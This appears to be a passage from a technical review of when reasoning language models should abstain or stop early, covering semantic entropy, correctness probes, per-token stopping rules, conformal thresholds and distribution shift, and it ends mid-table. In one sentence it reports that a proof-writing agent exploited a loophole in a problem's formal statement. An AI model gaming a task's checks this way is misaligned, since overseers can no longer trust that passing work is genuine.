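The last column is best read as an upper limit, because it includes right answers that appeared only briefly and by luck. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, and a model that wavers between multiple-choice options for that long will probably land on the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, because on image questions the models lost right answers more often when they had no options to choose from. A deployed system couldn't recover all these answers anyway, because it would need to know the correct answer to stop at the right moment.

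Repeated changes of answer are still a useful warning. Of the signs Zhou and colleagues examined, the number of times R1-32B had changed its provisional answer best predicted whether it would abandon a correct one. A system that keeps changing its answer could abstain or start a fresh attempt.

### Agreement among independent attempts

To measure agreement among fresh attempts, a system has to recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to do this. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the Danube" and "It's the River Danube" count as one. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, which is a measure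 of how widely the answers are spread:

**semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,**

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a system samples ten answers and nine have the same meaning. The entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33.

If the ten answers split into groups of four, three and three, it is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09.

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. A system that abstains above 0.7, for example, would answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

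The calculation uses only the sizes of the groups. If the nine matching answers are wrong and the tenth is right, the entropy is still 0.33, and the system releases a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because the answers then agree.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied these consistent errors in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). Each model gave one main answer per question and ten further samples for calculating the entropy. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3 4B's answers had zero entropy. Some of these were right and others wrong, so no entropy threshold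 could separate them.

Phillips and colleagues therefore added a correctness probe, trained on each model's activations from just before the model began to answer. A simple statistical model combined the probe's estimate with the entropy. The next table shows how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one on TriviaQA (chance is 50%).

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
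| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

The combination helped Qwen and Gemma but was worse than entropy alone for Llama and Ministral. Across the three question sets, it improved the ranking in only five of twelve cases. Averaged over the four models, the ranking score rose from 83% to 84% on TriviaQA but fell from 76% to 74% on BioASQ and from 70% to 69% on MedicalQA. On a measure that combines errors across all levels of coverage, it improved seven of the twelve cases. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

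The improvement is more consistent for measures that take less compute than for full semantic entropy, although Phillips and colleagues describe it as fairly consistent. The average probability of an answer's tokens ranked TriviaQA answers correctly only 65% of the time, and adding the probe raised this to 81%. That nearly matches semantic entropy without the ten extra samples or the comparison of meanings, but training the probe requires graded answers.

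On MedicalQA, the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly, and semantic entropy ranked a right answer above a wrong one just 70% of the time. These results suggest being more cautious than *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, which calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Larger models might do better, and none of these tests involved the long mathematical reasoning in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment.

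### When the budget runs out

Without budget forcing, a model that reaches its token limit stops without answering, which is in effect an unplanned abstention. Chen and Li's results show how this compares with forcing an answer. They tested two models on two sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The last column shows the share of the additional answers from forcing that were correct.

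| Model and problems | Right / wrong without forcing | Right / wrong with forcing | Additional answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DAPO | 7.0% / 0.4% | 28.0% / 1.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Omni-MATH | 8.7% / 0.3% | 14.3% / 2.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 35.4% / 0.8% | 53.2% / 14.6% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, Omni-MATH | 17.7% / 5.0% | 31.0% / 31.3% | 34% |

An unfinished trace is therefore not enough reason to abstain. With a one-point penalty, the additional answers are worth having when more than half of them are right, as in the first three rows. In the last row, forcing an answer adds about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The smaller model's forced answers look safer partly because it often failed to give a complete answer even when forced.

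A better approach is to force the system to answer, then use a confidence score to decide whether to release the answer. Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B to answer within the limit, rewarding only right answers. They then used 300 marked problems to choose a threshold, aiming for wrong answers on no more than 6.5% of all problems, including those on which the system abstained. On Omni-MATH, the threshold cut wrong answers from 41.8% of problems to 6.5%, but it also cut right answers from 38.8% to 18.0%. About 27% of the answers the system released were wrong.

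Chen and Li also tried deducting a point for each wrong answer during training. With a shorter limit of about 4,000 tokens, the model trained this way ran out of tokens on 58.2% of the DAPO problems, compared with 36.1% for the model rewarded only for right answers. It solved 29.4% of the problems, compared with 41.4% for the other model. Running out of tokens scored zero, while an attempt with less than an even chance of being right lost points on average, so training favoured reasoning that never finished. The model gave fewer wrong answers but also got less practice at solving problems.

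A failure to converge is some evidence about whether more reasoning will help. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer may stay the same either because it is right or because the problem is beyond the model. Its method therefore stops the reasoning when the model's confidence rises too slowly, as well as when it becomes high. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the high-confidence rule ended most of the problems the model could solve, and the slow-rise rule ended most of the others. However, the paper calls a problem unsolvable if the model can't solve it within the full token budget, so the same problem might be solvable with a larger budget.

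The 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, show how much a time limit can affect the number of problems an AI agent solves. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an agent that wrote proofs for a computer program to check. The agent solved four problems within two hours and ten by the end, one of them only after 46 hours. It later had to redo one proof that had exploited a loophole in the formal statement of the problem. With a two-hour limit, its operators would have seen eight failures, including six problems that the agent went on to solve. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports an agent that solved all twelve.

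A system that reaches its reasoning limit should report that it has not finished, without suggesting that the problem has no solution. The user can then decide whether to allow more reasoning or pass the problem to a stronger system or a person. More reasoning will not help if the question has no definite answer.

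## A rule that stops reasoning when success becomes unlikely

A fixed token limit cuts off a nearly finished solution and a hopeless one at the same point. *Knowing When to Quit*, which Hen Davidov and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Amazon presented at the 2026 ICML conference, proposes deciding separately for each run whether to stop. While the model reasons, a probe keeps estimating the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a set value, the system stops and abstains, and a person or a stronger model can take over.

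### How the rule works

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount r between 0 and 1. This amount is the value of the fallback, so r = 0.4 means that using it is worth four tenths of a right answer. With these payoffs, the general threshold formula gives a confidence threshold of r. Davidov and colleagues apply that threshold at every token instead of once.

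The rule compares r with a probability called the value of the text so far. This is the share of continuations that would end in a right answer if the model continued from the same text many times. It differs from the chance that the model's provisional answer is right, because the model may later correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

Slides for *Knowing When to Quit* show how one token can change the value. Asked for half of 24, a model has written "To halve 24: 24", and the value is 0.83. The next token will be a division sign with probability 0.82, which raises the value to 0.95, or a multiplication sign with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.27. The value before the token is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

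0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83.

In a longer invented run, r = 0.4 and each word or number counts as one token. A coat costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25% and then raises the reduced price by 25%, so the correct final price is £75.

| Token just written | Estimated chance of a right answer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (question only) | 0.70 | continue |
| 25% | 0.70 | continue |
| off | 0.71 | continue |
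| 80 | 0.72 | continue |
| is | 0.72 | continue |
| 60 | 0.82 | continue |
| Add | 0.81 | continue |
| 25% | 0.81 | continue |
| of | 0.80 | continue |
| 80 | 0.24 | stop and abstain |

The last token should have been 60. The estimate doesn't fall to zero, because the model might still correct the mistake. But continuing to the end would now earn 0.24 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.4, so the system stops. With r = 0.2, it would have continued.

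### What perfect estimates would guarantee

If the estimates are perfect, the rule never does worse on average than always answering. Whenever it stops, continuing would have earned less than r on average, and on every other run it gives the answer the model would have given anyway. The rule does strictly better if the model can reach a point where the value is below r. It also never does worse on average than deciding whether to answer from the question alone.

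The improvement depends on how abruptly the value falls. Each stop gains the difference between r and the value at that moment, which is 0.16 in the coat example. Unless the value was below r before reasoning began, it was still at least r one token earlier, so the gain can't exceed the drop caused by that one token. If no token changes the value by more than 0.02, a stop partway through gains at most 0.02 points, and its main benefit is the computation it saves.

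The rule can lose to a check at a fixed later point, because a trace that looks poor may recover. Suppose that after writing "25% of 80" the model has a 25% chance of noticing the mistake in its next sentence, which would raise the value to 0.9. Otherwise the value falls to 0.02. The average is still 0.24, so the rule stops and earns 0.4. A system that waited for the next sentence before deciding would continue in the first case and abstain in the second, and would earn

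0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525.

Waiting is worth 0.125 points more than stopping at once. Davidov and colleagues prove that the advantage of checking later is at most the chance that a stopped trace would have recovered by then, multiplied by how far its value would exceed r. In the example, this limit is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.125. If traces never recover after falling below r, checking later has no advantage.

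The rule is also provably the best possible one if the underlying model is optimal, meaning that no other model would earn a higher expected reward. Abstaining can prevent a bad outcome, but it can't improve the answers the model completes. The guarantee has little practical use for mathematics, because an optimal model would correctly answer every question that has a right answer and would never need to abstain on one.

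### Putting a price on waiting

The reward in this scheme has no penalty for generating tokens, so with perfect estimates, the highest-scoring policy would be to let the model finish its answer before deciding whether to release it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and r is 0.5. The rule stops immediately, for a reward of 0.5. A perfect check at the end would release the right answers and withhold the wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The argument for stopping early depends on the computation saved, which the reward doesn't include.

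In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) account for token use by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward, which is 1 for a right answer. The system continues only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for the extra tokens. At 0.00001 points per token, 1,000 more tokens reduce the reward by 0.01 points. In the coat example, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the next sentence took fewer than 12,500 tokens. At 0.0002 points per token, the highest penalty they used, the limit would be 625 tokens.

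Ehab and colleagues study when to stop reasoning and answer, and their system never abstains. But one of their theorems is relevant to any rule with a fixed threshold. Two unfinished traces may have the same chance of being right if stopped now, though only one has a promising next step, and a fixed threshold treats them alike. Even with exact probabilities, the best fixed threshold can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best stopping rule earns. The theorem relies on specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

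### Training the probe on finished traces

Nobody can observe the value of an unfinished trace directly, so Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer network to estimate it. They let each model solve practice problems, graded the finished traces, and recorded the activations in the model's last layer at every token. They labelled every token with its trace's final grade, and the network learned to predict that label from the activations. A 300-token trace with a wrong answer therefore supplies 300 examples labelled "wrong", even if the first 250 tokens contain no mistake.

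These labels are crude for any one trace, but they average out over many. Suppose 100 traces pass through similar activations and 30 of them end correctly. Training penalizes the probe by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The total penalty is about 61 if the probe outputs 0.3, 69 if it outputs 0.5 and 76 if it outputs 0.1, so the penalty is lowest when the probe outputs the true share. This works only if the activations contain enough information and the network is flexible enough to use it.

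Labelling finished traces takes much less compute than restarting the model many times from each token and counting the successes. Once trained, the probe adds one small calculation per token.

The experiments started from a target abstention rate, such as 90%, rather than a chosen r, and used held-out traces to find the threshold that would produce that rate. The rule stops a trace if any estimate in it falls below the threshold, so a 90% target requires a threshold above the lowest estimate in 90% of those traces. On new questions from the same set, the actual abstention rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

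This method only requires the estimates to be ordered correctly, whereas a threshold based on a real value for abstaining also requires them to be calibrated. Davidov and colleagues found that the estimates were often miscalibrated, so they converted the estimates into observed success rates before comparing rewards. After that correction, the rule earned a higher reward than the alternatives at each value of r they could test.

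### Results on school and olympiad mathematics

The tests used two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct, and two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). They compared the rule with three other methods: a probe that looks at the activations only once, asking the model whether it could answer the question correctly, and fine-tuning the model to produce an "abstain" or "do not abstain" token. Each of these methods decided whether to abstain either before any reasoning or at a fixed point, token 20 on GSM8K and token 100 on OlympiadBench.

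The table shows the results on OlympiadBench when the systems abstained on 90% of the questions. The last three columns give selective accuracy.

| Model | Right if it always answers | Checking at every token | Best method before reasoning | Best method at token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 69% | 75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% | 33% |

On GSM8K, the models got 88% and 87% of problems right without abstaining. The rule raised selective accuracy to 92% when they abstained on 10% of problems and to 99% when they abstained on 90%. It beat every competing method at every abstention rate on both sets of problems.

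A higher r makes the system abstain more often, and in these results selective accuracy rises with the abstention rate. The paper says at one point that a lower r raises selective accuracy, but its figures show the opposite.

The rule also saved a lot of computation. At a 10% abstention rate, the stopped traces had run for less than half their full length on average. At 90%, they had run for less than 15%, which would save about three quarters of the tokens if all traces were equally long. Deciding from the question alone generally saves more at low and moderate abstention rates, since it avoids all reasoning on the questions it declines, but the difference narrows as abstention becomes more common.

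On GSM8K, at abstention rates between 60% and 80%, half of the stops came within the first 9 to 14 tokens, before the model had done much reasoning. Yet methods that decided at token 20 barely improved accuracy at those rates. At a 70% abstention rate, the best of them had a selective accuracy of 87.1% for Phi-3, the same as with no abstention, while the token-by-token rule reached 97.5%. The rule's advantage therefore probably comes from the traces it lets through, which must pass a check at every token until the answer is complete. The experiments did not compare the rule with a single check on the finished answer, which might select traces just as well but would save no tokens.

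Probes trained on one set of problems also worked on the other. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. A probe trained on OlympiadBench lost slightly more when applied to GSM8K. Both transferred probes still beat all the rival methods. The two sets are fairly similar, since both contain mathematics problems with worked solutions, so this is a modest test of transfer.

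### The price in coverage

With a selective accuracy of 91% at a 90% abstention rate, the system answers ten out of 100 questions and gets about nine right. The next table compares this with always answering. Its last column gives the value of r above which abstaining on 90% of questions earns more.

| Model and problems | Always answers: right / wrong | 90% abstention: right / wrong | Break-even r |
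|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 43 / 57 | 9.1 / 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 16 / 84 | 6.4 / 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 88 / 12 | 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 87 / 13 | 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.86 |

For Phi-3 on olympiad problems, abstaining is worthwhile even if each abstention has little value, because the system gives up about ten right answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones. On GSM8K, it gives up about 78 right answers to avoid about 12 wrong ones, which makes sense only if the fallback is nearly as good as a right answer. For an easy test like this, a less extreme setting would usually be better. If Qwen abstained on 10 of every 100 GSM8K questions, it would get about 83 right and 7 wrong.

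At a 70% abstention rate on GSM8K, about five in six of the runs the rule stopped would have reached the correct answer. This is hard to avoid when the model is right 87% of the time and the system must decline most questions, but it means that a stop on an easy problem is poor evidence that the run was failing.

### How often a poor trace recovers

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model recovers after starting down a failed line of reasoning. They took 131 competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sometimes but not always solved, and picked one failed reasoning trace for each. The model solved the problems 50.3% of the time when starting from scratch and 38.3% of the time when continuing from the first 30% of a failed trace. The success rate fell further as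 the model received more of the failed trace.

A threshold of 0.4 would therefore stop a typical one of these traces at that point, while a threshold of 0.3 would let it continue, even though the original run failed. A fresh attempt succeeded 12 points more often than continuing did, which suggests that a system that abandons a trace could start again before handing the problem to a person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much compute it takes to repeat the first part.

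Training can make a model better at recovering from a bad start. Kim and colleagues trained versions of the model to continue from the beginnings of failed traces. Starting from the first 30% of a failed trace lowered the success rate of these versions by 3 to 7 points, compared with 12 for the original. A developer who improves a model this way would also need to retrain the probe, because the old one would underestimate the chance of recovery.

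In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where recovery becomes unlikely. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and restarted each wrong reasoning trace several times from many points along it. They counted a trace as recoverable at a point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from some later one, reached the right answer.

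More than half of the wrong traces were unrecoverable from the beginning, so stopping them early would have lost almost nothing. Another group became unrecoverable partway through, typically after 70% of the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The rest remained recoverable throughout. Stopping traces in these last two groups early would have given up a chance of success, though often a small one.

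An ideal probe would score unrecoverable traces lowest. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on final grades, much as Davidov and colleagues did, and found that it tended to do the reverse. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 76% of the time the probe gave a higher final score to a trace that had become unrecoverable than to one that was still recoverable. At the end of the trace, it rated 81% of the wrong traces that had become unrecoverable as at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that were still recoverable. A threshold of 0.5 at that point would have released most of the first group and stopped more than half of the second.

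This happened even though the probe was well calibrated on average. A second probe, trained partly on success rates from the restarted traces, mostly reversed the order. The two probes also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't prove that better labels caused the reversal. But it does show that the activations contain information that a probe trained on final grades can miss.

Outside mathematics, *When to Intervene?* (2026) recorded whether AI agents that operate computers corrected their own mistakes. The agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks. For agents like these, waiting a few steps after an apparent mistake would often be better than stopping at once. This assumes that the next steps do no harm, which is a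 safer assumption for a calculation than for an agent that can send an email.

### Many checks, and how to limit false stops

Checking at every token gives a noisy probe many chances to stop a run that would have succeeded. With 100 independent checks that each pass 99.9% of such runs, only about 90% of them would pass every check. Estimates at neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real loss should be smaller, but the estimate still has more chances to fall below the threshold in a long run than in a short one.

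Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with random errors added to the estimates. Errors about as large as the normal variation in the traces' lowest estimates reduced selective accuracy on GSM8K by 1% to 2%, and errors twice as large reduced it by 7% to 9%. Results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to these errors. Their method for choosing a threshold accounts for the repeated checks when it sets the overall abstention rate, but it does not limit how many runs the rule stops that would have succeeded.

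In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) check an agent after each of its first six rounds of action. They first set the share of successful runs that must pass every check, then choose the thresholds together to meet it. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a crafting game and a simulated shopping site. When 90% of successful runs had to survive, the system saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. When 97% had to survive, it saved 7% to 32%. By comparison, the 90% abstention setting on OlympiadBench kept only 21% of Qwen's right answers and 40% of Phi-3's.

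Ruan and colleagues calculate that an operator needs at least 149 successful test runs to certify, with 95% confidence, that the rule lets at least 98% of runs that would succeed continue to the end, and at least 299 to certify 99%. If the data can't support the target, their system doesn't stop any runs.

Another way to avoid reacting to one bad estimate is to let evidence accumulate. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method that keeps two running totals, one for signs that the model's intermediate answers are settling and one for signs that they aren't. The system answers if the first total reaches its limit, abstains if the second does, and otherwise reasons until the budget runs out. This reduces the risk from a single bad estimate but introduces another source of error, because the model can settle on a wrong answer.

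### Limits

The models in the main experiments are small and old by current standards, and one of them solved only 16% of the olympiad problems. A stronger model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more that look convincing, which would make a falling estimate harder to detect. It may also recover more often, which would make waiting more valuable. These tests did not measure either effect.

Mathematics also provides the grades that the probe needs, because the answer to an olympiad problem is right or wrong and a program can usually check which. For a legal opinion or a medical summary, somebody would have to grade thousands of finished responses, and a single grade for each response would not show which parts were sound. Davidov and colleagues applied the rule to one other task, avoiding toxic text, and used another language model to supply the grades. The rule worked well, but that task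 tests whether a response is acceptable, not whether the model knows the answer.

The probe needs a model's internal activations, which the developer can read but customers using the model through an online service usually can't. This limitation may matter less than it seems for a finished trace. Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe ranked a right trace above a wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% for a classifier using only features of the text, such as how often the model doubled back. The activations matter more early in a run. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, features of an agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round, when the probe was already informative.

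A developer can also train the model itself to give up, without using a probe. In a separate paper also called *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Guan, Zeng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the models they tested, including one with 235 billion parameters, almost never gave up. In one case, a model gave 0.3 as the value of its expression, which actually equalled 0.6.

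The researchers trained models with the same rewards as TruthRL, so giving up scores better than a wrong answer. Models gave up too rarely to learn from these rewards alone, so the researchers also copied failed attempts, replaced each wrong answer with an admission of failure, and trained on the copies. Among the puzzles Qwen3-8B did not solve, the share it answered wrongly fell from 65.5% to 7.0%, with no loss of overall performance. Because the copies keep all the failed reasoning, they teach the model to withhold a wrong answer more directly than they teach it to stop early.

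Finally, the rule gives abstaining the same value on every question and at every point in the reasoning. But a specialist may need a minute for one question and a day for another, and a partial solution may save some of that time. Davidov and colleagues note that a nearly solved question can be worth continuing even at moderate confidence, and suggest letting r depend on the text so far. The system would then also have to estimate how much the fallback is worth at each point, and the traces used to train the probe contain no information about that.

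## Abstention rules moved to unfamiliar questions

Developers choose a threshold by testing a system on a set of questions they have marked, but users ask other questions. A distribution shift is a difference between the two sets, for example in subject, difficulty, wording or language. Most results so far come from the same kind of questions researchers used to set the threshold, so they don't show whether it would work on other kinds.

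### A model that met two kinds of question

A model can be much less accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a string of words from the passage. They then tested it on a mixture of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, some of which used news articles or snippets of web pages. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in the other sets.

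The simplest abstention rule is to answer only when the model gives its answer a high enough probability. BERT gave lower probabilities to its answers on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough. At a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions from SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of both kinds, all answered with that probability. The model gets 62.5% of them right, so its confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated, although it is much too low for the familiar questions and too high for the unfamiliar ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, only the familiar questions are worth answering, but a single threshold can't separate them from the unfamiliar ones because their probabilities are the same.

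Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other sets, which was never the one used in the test. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer while keeping selective accuracy at 80% or 90%, averaged over all 20 combinations.

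| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Passage length helped because it differs between sources, so the calibrator can treat the same probability differently depending on where a question seems to come from. Removing passage length reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

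The calibrator had almost no advantage when all or none of the test questions came from SQuAD. BERT's probabilities ranked answers from a single source fairly well, but they weren't comparable between sources. This may explain why Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) got an apparently contrary result in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. They compared several methods on 17 datasets and found that none, calibrators included, consistently beat the model's own highest probability. They trained their calibrators only on familiar questions and scored each unfamiliar set separately, so their tests lacked the mixture in which a calibrator helps most.

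An overall accuracy of 80% can also hide a large difference between users. When Kamath and colleagues set the threshold on BERT's own probability to reach that figure, the system was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the unfamiliar questions it answered. With the calibrator, the figures were 89% and 60%, so someone who asked only unfamiliar questions would still have found about 40% of the answers wrong. The true error rate was probably somewhat lower, because marking required an exact match. In a sample of 100 confident "errors" from one pair of datasets, 62 were acceptable answers.

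### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A system could instead abstain on every question that looks unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues tried this by training a detector to recognize SQuAD questions from the same features the calibrator used. As the table shows, it did worse than BERT's own probability. BERT answered more than 40% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar sets, and the detector could not identify those correctly answered questions.

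When questions are unfamiliar, there is no longer evidence that a threshold works, though the answers may still be right. The finding that a probability of 0.6 means 80% accuracy comes from SQuAD. On a new source, accuracy at that probability could be 80% or 45%, and no result from SQuAD shows which. An operator who needs a known error rate has to grade some answers from the new source or find a signal that has proved stable across sources.

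Labeled examples from the new source are the better remedy when available. When Kamath and colleagues used 2,000 such examples, adding them to BERT's training data worked better than training a calibrator on them.

### Counting phrases in the reasoning

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, looked for a more stable signal in the text of the reasoning trace. They focused on ill-posed questions, which lack a fact needed to answer them or rest on a false premise. Reasoning models often remark on the problem in their traces and then answer anyway. The researchers' two rules count these remarks and stop the reasoning when there are too many. The system can then abstain or ask for the missing fact.

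To find the phrases, the researchers took 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and deleted everything before the final question. One shortened problem asks how much a woman makes every day at the farmers' market, without mentioning her ducks or the price of an egg. Four models attempted both versions of each problem. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell traces for the original problems from traces for the shortened ones, and found 740 short word sequences that consistently helped it do so. They kept the 102 that plainly express impossibility, speculation or a lack of information, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". Adding words such as "maybe" and "wait" did not consistently help, probably because models also write them while solving sound problems.

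Once the list of phrases exists, an operator can set either rule's threshold using only traces from answerable questions. This helps because nobody can foresee all the ways users' questions will be faulty. Both rules check the trace every 250 tokens and need only its text, not the model's activations.

One rule asks whether the phrases are arriving faster than usual. It treats them as a renewal process, a series of events separated by random gaps. From the answerable traces, the operator calculates the average gap between phrases, μ, and the variance of the gaps, σ². After t tokens of a new trace, about t/μ phrases should have appeared. If N have actually appeared, the test statistic is

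**Z = (N − t/μ)/√(tσ²/μ³).**

Z is the number of phrases above the expected number, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the gaps between phrases average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200. After 1,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.24. Ten phrases give a Z of 2.24, and eleven give 2.68.

To keep the total chance of a false stop at 5% over ten checks, the rule allows each check a chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. The corresponding limit for Z is about 2.57, so the system stops at eleven phrases but not at ten. The calculation assumes that the gaps are independent of one another and that the checks are too. Neither assumption is true of real text, and Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a practical approximation.

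Their other rule, which they call Maxwise, makes no assumption about the gaps. At each check, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens. A trace with two phrases in its first 250 tokens and three in its first 500 has densities of 0.008 and 0.006, so its highest density is 0.008. The operator finds the highest density of each of n answerable traces and sorts these values from lowest to highest. If α is the permitted rate of false stops, the threshold is the value at position

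**k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.**

With 99 traces and a permitted rate of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th lowest of the 99 values, which leaves four above it. If that value is 0.010, the system stops a new trace at the first check where its density exceeds 0.010.

### What the guarantee depends on

This method of setting a threshold belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that limit an error rate without assuming anything about the model. The limit here assumes that the highest density of a new answerable trace and the 99 already collected are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 values are equally likely to have come in any order. The new value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false stop is at most 5%. This limit requires at least 19 collected traces. With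 fewer, k is larger than n and the rule never stops anything.

Values are exchangeable if, for example, the questions behind them are independent draws from the same source. If the new question comes from a harder source on which the model expresses doubt more often, its value is more likely to be near the top, and the proof no longer applies. The method can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes systems in which several AI agents discuss a question and a conformal method produces a set of candidate answers. The set should have contained the right answer 90% of the time, but it did so only 74% of the time when the other agents all supported the same wrong answer.

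A valid guarantee limits only the average error rate, so it can fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a system gets 2% of its answers to easy questions wrong and 14% of its answers to hard ones. If three quarters of its answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 5%. If only half are, the rate is 8%, although the system performs as before on each kind. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested shifts of this sort. When the mix moved towards harder questions, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the limit. However, separate thresholds can make the system answer fewer questions. In another comparison, dividing the questions by subject and difficulty cut the share it answered from 85% to 48%.

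Chen and Li give an upper limit on the rate of wrong answers when questions come from a new source. With their target of 6.5%, the expected rate is at most 6.5% plus the total variation distance between the old and new sources, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. If one question in ten now comes from somewhere new and the rest are as before, the distance is at most 0.1 and the rate at most 16.5%. If every question comes from somewhere new, the distance can be as high as 1, which makes the limit useless because it exceeds 100%.

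### From GSM8K to other tests

Xie and colleagues set their thresholds on 200 answerable GSM8K problems, aiming for 5% false stops, and then applied them unchanged to four other tests. Each test has answerable questions and ill-posed versions of them. GSM-MC uses other GSM8K problems, with one key number removed in the ill-posed version. UMWP has simpler arithmetic problems, MiP has 52 harder ones, and the last test uses the school and college mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The study covered twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

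The researchers compared the phrase rules with three others, whose thresholds they set by the conformal method. One stops a trace that exceeds a length limit. The other two make the model give trial answers as it reasons. One of these stops the trace if the model's confidence in its answers is too low, and the other stops it if the probabilities are spread over too many different answers. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of answerable questions on which the rule stopped (false stops), then, after the slash, the percentage of ill-posed questions on which it stopped (detections).

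| Rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 4.5 / 32.2 | 0.6 / 8.6 | 20.7 / 61.5 | 12.9 / 39.9 |
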